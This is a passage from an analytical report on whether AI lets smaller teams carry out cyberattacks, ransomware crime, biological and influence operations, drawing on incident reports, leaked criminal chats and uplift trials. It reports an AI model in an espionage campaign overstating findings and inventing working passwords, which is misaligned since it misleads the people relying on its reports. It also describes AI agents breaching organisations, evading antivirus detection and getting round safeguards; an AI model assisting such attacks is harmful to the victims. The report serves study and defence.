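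An AI model drew up the schedule and invented the three teams, and no human programmers tested whether the job would take them that long, so the comparison doesn't show that one person did three teams' work 30 times faster. The number of lines is also a weak measure, because AI can write more code than a task needs. Check Point's researchers gave the plans to a similar AI tool and got code that resembled the original. This strengthens the case that AI wrote VoidLink, but it doesn't show how many people were giving the instructions.

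Even so, VoidLink is one of the better examples of AI replacing skilled labour. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes a developer with deep security knowledge who set coding rules in advance and had the AI build VoidLink in stages, with tests for each. A novice would not have known what to ask for. AI replaced most of the programmers a hacking operation would need, but the developer would still have needed targets, a way into their networks and somebody to use what the program collected.

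Other criminals used AI mainly to go faster, as Hack The Box's elite teams did. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective with a record of large data thefts, using separate tools. One broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in around three hours. The gain was mainly speed because the collective already knew how to steal data on this scale.

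Fast attacks sometimes failed. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking platforms, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed.

Some attackers who used AI still did the most important work themselves. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking operator who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to find targets, obtain tools and launch attacks automatically. The operator breached three organisations, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026), but Unit 42 found that the confirmed damage came from work the operator did by hand.

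### Did states cut staff or attempt more?

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* attributes the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

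Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. Human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. Claude did the searching, exploitation and sorting between those decisions, and wrote notes that let one operator take over from another.

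Anthropic gives two examples of how the time was divided:

| Task | Claude's working time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the operator's shorter time is matched with Claude's shorter time, and the longer with the longer, the operator spent 3–6% as long as Claude did. At that rate, one person could in principle oversee 18 to 30 such tasks at once. In practice the number would be lower, because the operators also had to build and maintain the software that coordinated the agents and check Claude's claims carefully. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

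If the 10–20% figure measures working hours, a group that would otherwise have needed 20 operators could have managed with two to four. But Anthropic inferred the division of labour from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and did not estimate how many people were involved. It found signs that the group handed its access to "additional teams" for longer operations, which suggests an organisation that had automated the first stage of its work but still used people for the later stages.

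A Russian espionage case is similar. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that GTG-20006 had targeted, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies and drone makers in Ukraine and Europe. The group took emails from at least eight organisations and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

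The group most clearly saved labour on software maintenance. Malware developers normally have to rework a program each time security products start detecting it. This group had AI agents watch for detections and keep changing the program until the products no longer detected it. People mainly adjusted the agents' instructions and decided whom to target. A group that once needed several developers and testers for this work might now need one person to supervise the agents.

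Neither case shows that a state reduced its staff. The Russian group worked on email accounts, phones, hotel networks and security cameras in regions from North Africa to Southeast Asia, which suggests it was expanding its operations rather than saving on staff. But it may have had a similar reach before it adopted AI. Finding out would require staff numbers or workload records from before and after.

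States also have good reason to keep their staff. An intelligence agency usually has more possible targets than it can pursue, so it can use any hours AI saves for more operations. Even if no state employee lost a job, the minimum team size would still have fallen, because a smaller group could now carry out one of those operations.

### Why the cases are weak evidence about team size

The cases differ in what investigators counted and in how they found out:

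| Case | People involved | Organisations tried | Organisations entered | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, 2025 | One | Unknown | At least 17, potentially | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Novice with Claude and Codex | One | Unknown | At least 14 | A server's owner copied his files |
| Cairn user | One, apparently | Over 1,200 websites | Over 100 | The user left the system open to view |
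| Hacktivist (GTG-50029) | One | 42 | At least 14 | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Changsha group (GTG-10007) | Several, including two students | About 50 | At least three | Anthropic's monitoring |
| DeepSeek operator | One, apparently | 460 | Three | The operator exposed the files |
| GTG-1002 | Unknown | About 30 | A handful | Anthropic's monitoring |
| GTG-20006 | More than one | Over 20 | At least eight | Anthropic's monitoring |

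The hacktivist entered a third of the organisations on the list, the Cairn user about 8% and the DeepSeek operator fewer than 1%. These rates can't be used to rank the attackers, because the hacktivist had chosen specific organisations while the other two searched widely for anything vulnerable. They do show that AI has made failed attempts take little effort.

Most of the headcounts are guesses, and an error of even a few people matters when estimating a minimum team size. Investigators tend to infer one person from one account, one language and one style of instruction, but colleagues can share an account and one person can run several. In February 2026, Amazon attributed a campaign that breached more than 600 firewalls in five weeks to a small group or possibly just one person, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026).

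Secondhand accounts can also understate a team's size. Anthropic wrote that two of the operators in Changsha were undergraduates. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the group as "two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated exploit foundry", leaving out the other members. Reports of lone attackers also leave out the programmers who wrote Cairn and similar tools, and the criminals who steal and resell access to AI services.

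Investigators don't see a fair sample of attacks either. Anthropic said its 2026 cases were the most notable and novel it had found and "aren't typical misuse". It can monitor only its own models, and it has commercial reasons to stress their power and its vigilance. Security companies, which reported most of the other cases, sell protection against the attacks they describe.

Many of those other cases became public only because the attacker made a mistake. The novice, the Cairn user, the DeepSeek operator and VoidLink's developer all exposed their own files. Careful attackers are therefore missing from the record, and Check Point warned that the most capable ones leave far fewer traces. Beginners who gave up quickly are missing too, because nobody writes reports about them. So the known cases could understate what experts achieve with AI and overstate how often novices succeed.

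Investigators sometimes can't tell what kind of organisation is behind an attack. In *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the security company Tenable examined the evidence about an August 2026 campaign against Taiwan. Only one company had published an analysis of the attackers' files. Tenable thought the culprit was most likely a contractor or patriotic hacker, but it could not rule out a state agency. The campaign could have involved anywhere from one person to a whole department.

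Nobody observed the same attackers working without AI, which is the hardest problem in judging how much it helped them. Anthropic says the campaigns in its 2026 report would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed judgement, but the teenagers of LAPSUS$ managed some large break-ins before such tools existed. Some of the recent victims also had weak protection that a patient person could have defeated by hand. The best available comparison would be an experienced group's output before and after it adopted AI. ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 both have earlier records, though a rise in their number of victims could also come from practice or new criminal suppliers.

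### Faster attacks or new attackers?

Anthropic concluded from its cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, was more cautious on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI had made the attackers faster, more persistent and able to work at larger scale and lower cost. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was "new or novel", and the AI agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked.

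The NCSC's findings are consistent with a fall in the minimum team size for common kinds of attack, because an attack can use nothing new and still need fewer people. Anthropic also described the methods in its cases as familiar and found none that depended on an entirely novel technique. Even the hacktivist's WordPress flaw, though previously unknown, was an ordinary kind of weakness. If typical attackers already had the tools, they lacked the time and knowledge to use them against hundreds of targets, and agents can now provide much of both.

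Anthropic's own cases don't support its stronger claim that intent is now the main difference between state-sponsored and other attackers. None of the lone attackers is known to have stayed hidden in a well-defended network for many months. GTG-1002 had other teams to continue its work, and the criminal who wanted Anthropic's unreleased model never got it. States also have advantages that no AI service provides, such as human agents and access acquired years ago. A careful individual might have carried out long-term espionage unnoticed, but these cases don't show that anyone did.

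On 3 November, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both observations could be correct if some attackers had switched from manual methods to AI without the total number of attacks growing much.

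After two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC on 1 December called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The NCSC was judging what the strongest models can do in a test. Its November findings covered attackers who had used cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the company's most capable models either. Real attacks so far therefore reveal little about what a small team could do with the best AI now available.

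## How does AI change the economics and size of criminal groups?

Criminals who hack for money pay for labour out of their earnings, so AI can change how many people they need and which targets are worth attacking. Before AI, the largest groups had hundreds of members, but a trade in criminal services also let one or two people carry out attacks they could not have prepared themselves.

### Why Conti had so many staff

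Conti was one of the most successful ransomware groups. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can charge for the key. In February 2022, after Conti declared support for Russia in the war with Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher published the group's internal chats. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 168,000 of the messages.

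One manager at Conti listed 81 staff with a monthly payroll of $146,294, or about $1,800 per person. The main team had 52 members, 16 people worked on reverse engineering, six did research, four gathered information from public sources and three were on a new team. Other people broke into networks and negotiated with victims.

The size of the whole group is uncertain. The chats contain 463 aliases, but one person can use several. *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business*, a report by Sancho and Fuentes for the security company Trend Micro, puts the total at about 350 people, of whom about 60 drew their pay from a shared bitcoin fund.

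Much of the work was routine, such as running servers and hiding malware from antivirus products. Gray and colleagues judged that the most important members were the managers who oversaw this work and approved pay. Conti's growth also created new jobs, including a human resources manager and six specialists, who recruited partly through ordinary job sites. Some recruits didn't know they were working for criminals, and managers gave them vague or false answers when they asked.

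Ordinary staff cost little compared with the ransoms. The largest likely payment that Gray and colleagues traced, to Conti or its predecessor Ryuk, was $9.5 million. If the group kept a fifth and its partners took the rest, the group's share would have paid the 81 people for 13 months. Replacing developers who earned about $2,000 a month with AI would therefore add little to the profits of a group this successful. A small crew has more to gain from AI, because it could get the same work done without recruiting, deceiving and managing dozens of people.

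Most criminal groups are small. Sancho and Fuentes sorted them into three sizes and gave an example of each:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and affiliates | 1–5 | 6–49 | 50 or more |
| Annual revenue | Under $500,000 | Up to $50 million | $50 million or more |
| Layers of management | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Example | Scan4You, which tested malware against antivirus products | MaxiDed, which rented servers to criminals | Conti |
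| Staff in the example | 2, plus resellers | More than 6 | About 350 |
| Estimated annual revenue of the example | $180,000 | $925,000 | At least $75 million |

Revenue per employee was $90,000 at Scan4You and about $214,000 at Conti, but this doesn't show that growth made criminals more productive. Conti's revenue includes the money that went to its partners. If it kept only a fifth, the figure would be about $43,000 per employee. The three groups also ran different businesses. Sancho and Fuentes thought large groups suffered more from internal politics, poor performers and distrust.

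### Renting what a small crew lacks

Early hackers mostly built their own tools. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe how beginners later started using tools that other people had written, and many needed help to operate them. Sellers found it more profitable to provide a finished service than to sell a tool and then support the customer. Some criminals now specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access, while others rent out hijacked computers.

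Ransomware became a rental business too. LockBit, a group active since about 2019, leases its software to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and share the ransom with LockBit. In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit and published a database from its management system, covering December 2024 to April 2025. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found 75 user accounts in the database, 62 of them labelled "newbie" by LockBit. The cheapest membership cost $777, and LockBit typically took 19–20% of a ransom.

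A LockBit affiliate could work alone and still depend on the group's programmers, its negotiation site and perhaps a broker who had sold the affiliate access to the victim's network. Renting ransomware reduced the number of people a crew had to recruit much more than it reduced the number whose work went into an attack.

### Hire, buy or use AI?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies hire staff when they could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that buying has its own costs, because a company has to find suppliers, agree on terms and make sure they deliver. Hiring makes sense when these costs are higher than the cost of managing employees.

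Hiring employees and buying from suppliers are both risky for criminals, because an employee might talk to the police and they can't sue a supplier who cheats them. The ransomware group Conti hired people for work it needed every day, such as maintaining its software. It left many of the break-ins to affiliates, whose commission gave them a reason to work hard without close supervision.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (Garg and Dev, 2024) uses Coase's theory of the firm to argue that AI will lead criminals to do more of the work themselves instead of hiring suppliers. One reason is that AI may be more reliable. Suppose an attack depends on five suppliers, each of whom delivers 90% of the time. All five will deliver in only 59% of attacks. If the crew uses AI for three of the jobs and it succeeds 98% of the time at each, all five jobs will get done in 76% of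 attacks. Using AI that is no more reliable than the suppliers wouldn't improve these odds, though it may still save money.

AI can replace some of a criminal group's employees and suppliers, but it does some of their jobs better than others. Most of the 81 people on the Conti manager's list seem to have done technical work or research, and AI agents can now do much of that work. Among suppliers, freelance programmers seem the most exposed to replacement. Hughes and colleagues found many forum members reporting in 2026 that prices for software work were falling and jobs were becoming scarce.

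Replacing LockBit would be harder. An affiliate who wrote ransomware with AI could keep the roughly $20,000 that LockBit takes from a $100,000 ransom, but would lose the use of LockBit's name and its sites for negotiating and publishing stolen files. Access brokers can use AI agents themselves, and if they pass the savings on to customers, buying access could remain easier than breaking in.

Garg and Dev also predict that a few large groups will sell AI tools and infrastructure to everyone else, which would make most crews smaller but more dependent on a supplier. Their position paper has no data, and the recent cases suggest that crews get their tools elsewhere, since many of the attackers used commercial AI models or free software such as Cairn. Hughes and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that a customer could buy and leave running for income, but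 they found no market for one on the forums they studied.

### When is an attack worth the cost?

A criminal who wants to make money should attempt an attack only if:

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt + expected penalty

The payoff is the average gain from a successful break-in, including the many that earn nothing. The expected penalty is the chance that the attempt leads to punishment, multiplied by the attacker's loss if punished.

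Based on figures in Claims Journal, the AI agents in the Cairn campaign cost about $4 for each website they tried and about $50 for each one they entered. They got into about one in 12. The costs exclude the hacker's own time and equipment.

Without AI, a developer earning Conti's $2,000 a month, or about $12.50 an hour, would cost $250 per attempt if each website took 20 hours. At the same success rate, each successful break-in would cost $3,000. The 20 hours is an assumption, and a developer who gave up quickly on difficult sites would spend less time.

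Suppose also that each attempt carries a one in 10,000 chance of an arrest that the attacker would pay $500,000 to avoid. This adds an expected penalty of $50 per attempt. The profit per attempt is then:

| Average gain from a break-in | Human labour | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$292 | −$46 |
| $1,000 | −$217 | $29 |
| $5,000 | $117 | $363 |

AI lowers the smallest average gain that makes an attack worthwhile from $3,600 to $650. The new targets are those with an average gain between these amounts, such as small firms that would pay a $20,000 ransom after one in 20 break-ins, for an average of $1,000. Firms that yield an average of $5,000 were already profitable to attack, and AI triples the profit.

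The threshold falls by 82% in this example, less than the 98% fall in the cost of an attempt, because most of the remaining cost is the risk of arrest. An attacker who lives where the police ignore crimes against foreigners might face almost no penalty, and could profit from any site worth more than $50. AI therefore makes deterrence more important, but only where the police can reach the attacker.

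AI can also make difficult targets profitable by reducing the expert labour each attempt requires. Suppose a break-in at a well-defended company takes 1,000 hours of expert work at $50 an hour, succeeds 5% of the time and earns $500,000. The expected gain is $25,000, half the cost of the labour. If AI agents cut the human work to 150 hours and add $500 in fees, the attempt costs $8,000 and becomes profitable, unless the expected penalty exceeds $17,000. Even with agents, few people could direct such an attack.

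### Attacker scarcity

Many companies that a skilled criminal could profitably attack escape because there are too few skilled criminals. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity". Its example is a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion because the experts have more valuable targets. Security teams also rely on this scarcity when they plan for a limited number of serious attacks.

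Criminal groups have limited expert time, so they can't attack every profitable target. Suppose a crew of ten has 20,000 working hours a year and each intrusion takes 1,000. It can attack only 20 companies a year, so it picks the 20 most attractive. If AI reduces the human work to 150 hours per intrusion, the crew can attack 133. A 50-person company then becomes a target only if it is among the 133 most attractive.

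On these figures, making existing experts faster would reduce scarcity but not end it. It would end for most companies only if many more people could run such attacks, or if agents needed so little attention that one person could pursue thousands of targets. The Cairn user came close to the second, though only with public websites.

Irregular argues that AI can have this effect without carrying out a whole attack, by speeding up the steps that used to require a specialist. As evidence, it describes an expert-level exercise in forging digital signatures, a kind of task that was until recently at the limit of what AI models could do. This supports the claim that specialist skill is becoming less scarce, but it doesn't show that small companies are receiving more expert attacks. Irregular also sells security evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

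### Getting paid

An attacker earns nothing from a break-in until they collect a ransom or sell something. The leaked LockBit database contained 208 negotiation chats, and the victim never took part in many of them. Castaño and colleagues found 25 bitcoin addresses in the chats. Nineteen had received a total of 6.8 bitcoin, about $700,000 at the May 2025 exchange rate.

After LockBit's cut, that would be about $7,500 for each of the 75 accounts over more than four months, less than a Conti developer earned in salary. The true figure was probably higher, because LockBit also received bitcoin from senders the researchers could not link to a chat, and some affiliates offered discounts for payment in Monero, a harder-to-trace cryptocurrency. Many of the accounts may have belonged to people who never completed an attack. Even so, cheap access to professional ransomware evidently didn't make most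 of these newcomers rich.

AI can help negotiate the ransom. Castaño and colleagues found that LockBit's affiliates kept returning to the same few subjects, such as the price, the deadline and a free test of the decryption, so a chatbot could handle most of these conversations. Affiliates also searched the stolen files for bank statements and insurance contracts to work out how much a victim could afford. Claude did the same for the extortionist that Anthropic caught in 2025.

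It is harder to use AI to gain a victim's trust. Before paying, a company has to believe that the criminals will restore its files and won't publish them. A new crew has no reputation to protect, so its promises are less credible than an established group's. Even LockBit sometimes failed to restore files, and victims complained in the chats. After police from several countries seized LockBit's systems in 2024, the group soon resumed its attacks, but its revenue fell by almost 80%, so working ransomware was clearly not enough to sustain its income.

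The attackers then have to turn cryptocurrency into money they can spend. Anyone can follow bitcoin payments on the public ledger, so criminals need exchanges or middlemen to hide where the money came from. In the LockBit case, more than a quarter of the ransom money went straight to exchanges, and much of the rest passed through two large addresses that exchanges controlled. Gray and colleagues found that Conti members sent millions of dollars to exchanges that check their customers' identities. Such an exchange can freeze an account or give the owner's name to the police. AI might help someone pass an identity check with a fake video, but moving more money attracts more attention.

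These limits mean that income can grow much more slowly than the number of break-ins. Suppose one victim in ten is willing to pay, and a crew can negotiate with five paying victims a month and launder their ransoms. Fifty break-ins a month would supply all five. With AI the crew might manage 500 break-ins, which would yield 50 victims willing to pay, but it could still collect from only five. It would earn more by choosing the five richest, but its income would grow tenfold only if their ransoms were ten times as large.

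To collect from more victims, a criminal group would need more negotiators or launderers. AI could therefore change whom the group employs without making it much smaller. It might have fewer programmers and more people who handle money. Selling stolen data takes fewer people than extortion, but if many groups do it at once, the price of the data is likely to fall.

The novice who used Claude and Codex also seems to have had trouble making money from his break-ins. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues found in 2026 that many forum members announced they had finished a piece of software with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

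### Evidence from criminal forums

Hughes and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI has changed ordinary cybercrime less than the well-known cases suggest. They searched for discussions of AI in CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Their main sample contained 97,895 threads started between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these threads, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 others.

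They found much interest in AI but little successful use of it for hacking. Chatbots advertised as "Dark AI", supposedly built for crime, attracted long discussions and requests for free access, but hardly any reports of success. Skilled members used ordinary AI tools to save time on general programming. Beginners found the tools less useful than the ready-made scripts already available. AI therefore provides little uplift to someone who could already download a working tool.

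AI made more difference to businesses that were already automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. The developers' safeguards also seemed to work. From late 2024, members complained that most ways around them stopped working within a week. This makes it harder to build a lasting criminal service on someone else's model, though it doesn't stop a determined individual.

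The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summed up its message to industry as "don't panic yet". Its main sample ended before most of the cases in which agents did nearly all the work, but Hughes and colleagues later analysed another 575 threads, extending their data to 10 July 2026. From January 2026, forum members adopted Claude widely for programming. They mostly used agents for administrative tasks and bots, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. The researchers found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026.

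The strongest signs of change came after that date. In August, Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations, Claims Journal reports. In September, Gambit documented a campaign that used AI agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. The Cairn campaign began later that month, and the NCSC dated a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks to the same period. The forum study can't show whether ordinary criminals have since learned to use agents this way.

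The study also covers only forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that closed groups may behave differently, but they argue that if AI were transforming hacking, sellers would have offered tools and guides on the open forums. This is a reasonable inference from earlier criminal technologies. It is weaker for agents, because a criminal who can get the work done with an ordinary AI subscription has less reason to buy from other criminals or ask them for help. Low activity on the forums could therefore mean that AI is replacing suppliers.

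A few people can also cause a sharp rise in attacks while most criminals carry on as before. One person as prolific as the Cairn user would hardly affect a study of what thousands of forum members discuss. The finding that most criminals were struggling with AI therefore still looks sound for the period up to July 2026, but it is poor evidence of how much damage the most capable users could do by the autumn.

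## Does AI also shrink the teams behind biological, influence and political operations?

Other hostile operations depend less on computers than hacking does, which limits how many people AI can replace. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to handle living material. A propagandist can do most of the work at a desk but still has to reach an audience, and someone who wants to seize a government needs soldiers and officials to obey. Headcount wasn't always the main obstacle in these fields, although the best-known organisations had hundreds or thousands of staff.

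### Large biological programmes and a single insider

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. By the highest estimates, it employed about 60,000 people, at least half of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. Some estimates put the programme's spending near a billion dollars a year in the late 1980s. Anthropic notes in its September 2026 report on misuse that most of Biopreparat's researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

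Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan in the early 1990s, hundreds of millions of dollars and a number of science graduates. It tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died. One reason was that its anthrax strain was harmless. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, killing more than a dozen people in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

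In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to US journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades, had prepared and sent the letters alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from.

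The Soviet programme prepared weapons for a war between superpowers, so its staff size is a poor guide to how many people a small attack needs. The cult and the letters make a closer comparison. Aum had far more people and money than Ivins, but he had the skill, the material and a working laboratory. If the FBI was right that Ivins acted alone, the minimum team size for a small biological attack was already one before AI. AI can't reduce that number, but it could increase how many people are able to carry out such an attack alone.

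### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do skilled laboratory work alone. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Three of their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus. A randomly chosen half of the participants could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other half could use only the internet.

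Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this too could be chance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

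The trial had too few successes to measure AI's effect precisely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. The result is hard to reconcile with a 27% success rate for novices with AI. But AI could still double a very low rate, because the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

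The result also suggests that adding people could partly make up for inexperience. About 6% of participants completed the core tasks, so a dozen working independently would have about an even chance that at least one would succeed. One trained biologist would probably be more useful than the dozen. The 6% rate and the even chance both overstate what novices could do outside the study, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

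### Why AI helped more at a desk

AI helped novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on problems from eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants had no scientific background, and 47 had a science or engineering background and could program. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts without AI for four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

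According to the commentary *Novice Uplift?*, novices' accuracy rose from 5% to 17% with AI, so even after the fourfold gain they still failed about five times in six. The laboratory and computer results measure different things, but the top of the laboratory trial's range (2.62) almost meets the bottom of the computer study's range (2.63). The real difference in uplift could therefore be smaller than the contrast between "no effect" and "four times as accurate" suggests.

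Part of the difference is that a question on a computer requires only the right answer, while laboratory work also requires someone to carry it out, often in many steps over several days. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn manual skills, and learn what healthy cells look like, more easily from a demonstration than from text.

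Novices also had trouble getting good advice and recognising bad advice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Participants with access to AI became less confident in it, while those without access became more confident in it.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examines the laboratory trial's chat logs and notebooks to see where participants went wrong. In one task, participants first had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could work out on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, but many of them had also asked for wrong materials and then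 used those. By the new count, only 29 people had attempted something that could have worked. Because only 12 of the 56 finished the task, the original count had made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

Twelve of the 29 succeeded (41%), compared with 16% of everyone in the AI group. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, twice the actual number. This is probably an overestimate, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. It still suggests that bad advice from AI accounted for a substantial share of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

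No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. This evidence is about the quality of the advice, and it would take a trial to show how much more novices achieve with it than without it.

AISI's results also point to more uplift than Hong and colleagues found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus, and that AISI tested this in a real laboratory. Writing instructions is desk work, so the gain is close to what Zhang and colleagues found. AISI also said its internal studies showed that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory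 tasks. But some people succeed without AI too, as five did in Hong and colleagues' trial, so measuring uplift requires comparing success rates with and without AI.

Some biologists think inexperience never did much to prevent misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because 55% of novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task experts had expected beginners to find hard without a mentor. But very few novices completed all three core tasks, and an attacker would have to complete the hard ones too.

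Amazon tested planning instead of laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little relevant education to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with an AI model and some with only public tools. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. Amazon was assessing a model before release, so it had an interest in finding that the model helped little, though it did report the radiological result. Turning a written plan into a weapon would also take several more steps.

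### Automated laboratories and trained scientists

Robots could eventually do some of the manual work. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. AutoDNA worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Such a laboratory shifts the need for expertise from the person who requests an experiment to the people who run the facility. A hostile user might need no skilled colleagues, but would have to get a request past the staff or own the laboratory.

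Trained scientists can already do the manual work, so AI's help with reading, planning and analysis is more useful to them. All five cases of possible biological misuse in Anthropic's report involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. In one case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had an AI model draft a complete research grant application in about an hour. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged that the models' help was mainly clerical. In these cases AI saved labour inside established institutions, but there is no sign that a smaller group replaced a larger one.

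Even a large gain for novices might not increase the danger proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely they would consider a human-caused outbreak if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood. This estimate is a judgement, but it makes sense if most people who could carry out such an attack do not want to, and if those who do must also obtain materials and avoid arrest.

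### From a troll factory to one account

Influence operations try to change what people believe while hiding who is behind the message. They used to take many people, and the best-known example is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg. US prosecutors said in 2018 that it employed hundreds of people, and that by July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on the project aimed at Americans. Its wider operation, which also covered Russia and other countries, had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million. Staff posed as Americans online and worked shifts matched to US time zones. Other departments handled graphics, data analysis, computer systems and finance.

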